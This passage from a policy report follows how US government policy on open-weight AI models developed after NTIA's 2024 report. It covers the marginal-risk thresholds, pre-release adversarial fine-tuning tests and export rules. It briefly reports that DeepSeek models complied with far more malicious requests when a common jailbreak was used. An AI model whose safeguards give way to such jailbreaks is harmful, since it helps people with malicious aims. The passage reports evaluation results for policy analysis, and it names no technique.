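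The report's judgement on weapons is now out of date. NTIA wrote in July 2024 that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than information on the internet did, though it expected that future models might. In May 2025 Anthropic released its closed model Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. By NTIA's reasoning, future open models may pose the same risk.

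Open models were also catching up. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests. OpenAI had previewed o1 four months earlier.

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned a copy to perform as well as possible on biology and hacking tasks, as an attacker might. The altered model did worse than o3, OpenAI's closed model at the time, and in biology it did only slightly better than existing open models. This was close to the marginal-risk test that NTIA had described, but OpenAI ran it on its own product and decided for itself what result was acceptable.

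Actual misuse is harder to measure. When someone runs a model privately, its developer has no record of how they use it. Reports of misuse come largely from companies with closed models, so they probably undercount cases involving open ones.

### Collecting evidence, evaluating it and acting

NTIA proposed that the government first collect evidence through research, audits and tests of open and closed models. It would choose indicators for each risk and set thresholds for them in advance. Officials would then compare the evidence with the thresholds and track the gap between closed and open models. If the evidence crossed a threshold and the marginal risks substantially outweighed the benefits, they would consider restricting access to models or reducing the risk in some other way.

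An example in the report's appendix concerns a person who wants to build a weapon. The two indicators are how much training the person needs with a model's help, from a doctorate down to none, and how hard the materials are to get. If someone with a master's degree could succeed with materials from a specialist supplier that faces no legal restrictions, the government should consider restricting either the models or the materials. If the materials are already heavily regulated but an average person could still succeed, restricting models is the only option listed.

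The example makes ITI's idea of shared responsibility more concrete, since a chemical supplier may be better placed to stop an attack than the model's developer. NTIA also thought the most effective measures would often come downstream of the weights. But it offered the example as a template, without real thresholds, and did not name a single agency to run the whole cycle. It also admitted the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks.

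### Federal policy since the report

It is unclear whether the government ever set up the full cycle, but parts of it exist. In September 2025, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. It found that they trailed the best American models and complied with far more malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak. NTIA wanted this kind of evidence, but without agreed thresholds, officials can't use it to determine when to act.

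Federal policy has otherwise moved towards promoting open models. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued an export rule that covered the weights of the most powerful closed models and exempted published weights. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule. In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which treats open models as valuable for innovation, research and American influence abroad. The plan leaves the choice between open and closed release to developers, but calls for the government to create a supportive environment for open models. It directs NTIA to bring interested parties together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt them.

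The plan still calls for the government to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, but it has no equivalent of NTIA's thresholds for restricting weights.

ITI's later position on open release is not established. In December 2024 it signed a joint letter on AI export controls with TechNet, CCIA, SIIA and the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIIA, 2024), but the letter is weak evidence of ITI's views on publishing weights. It is also unclear whether ITI has taken a public position on the Action Plan's support for open models.
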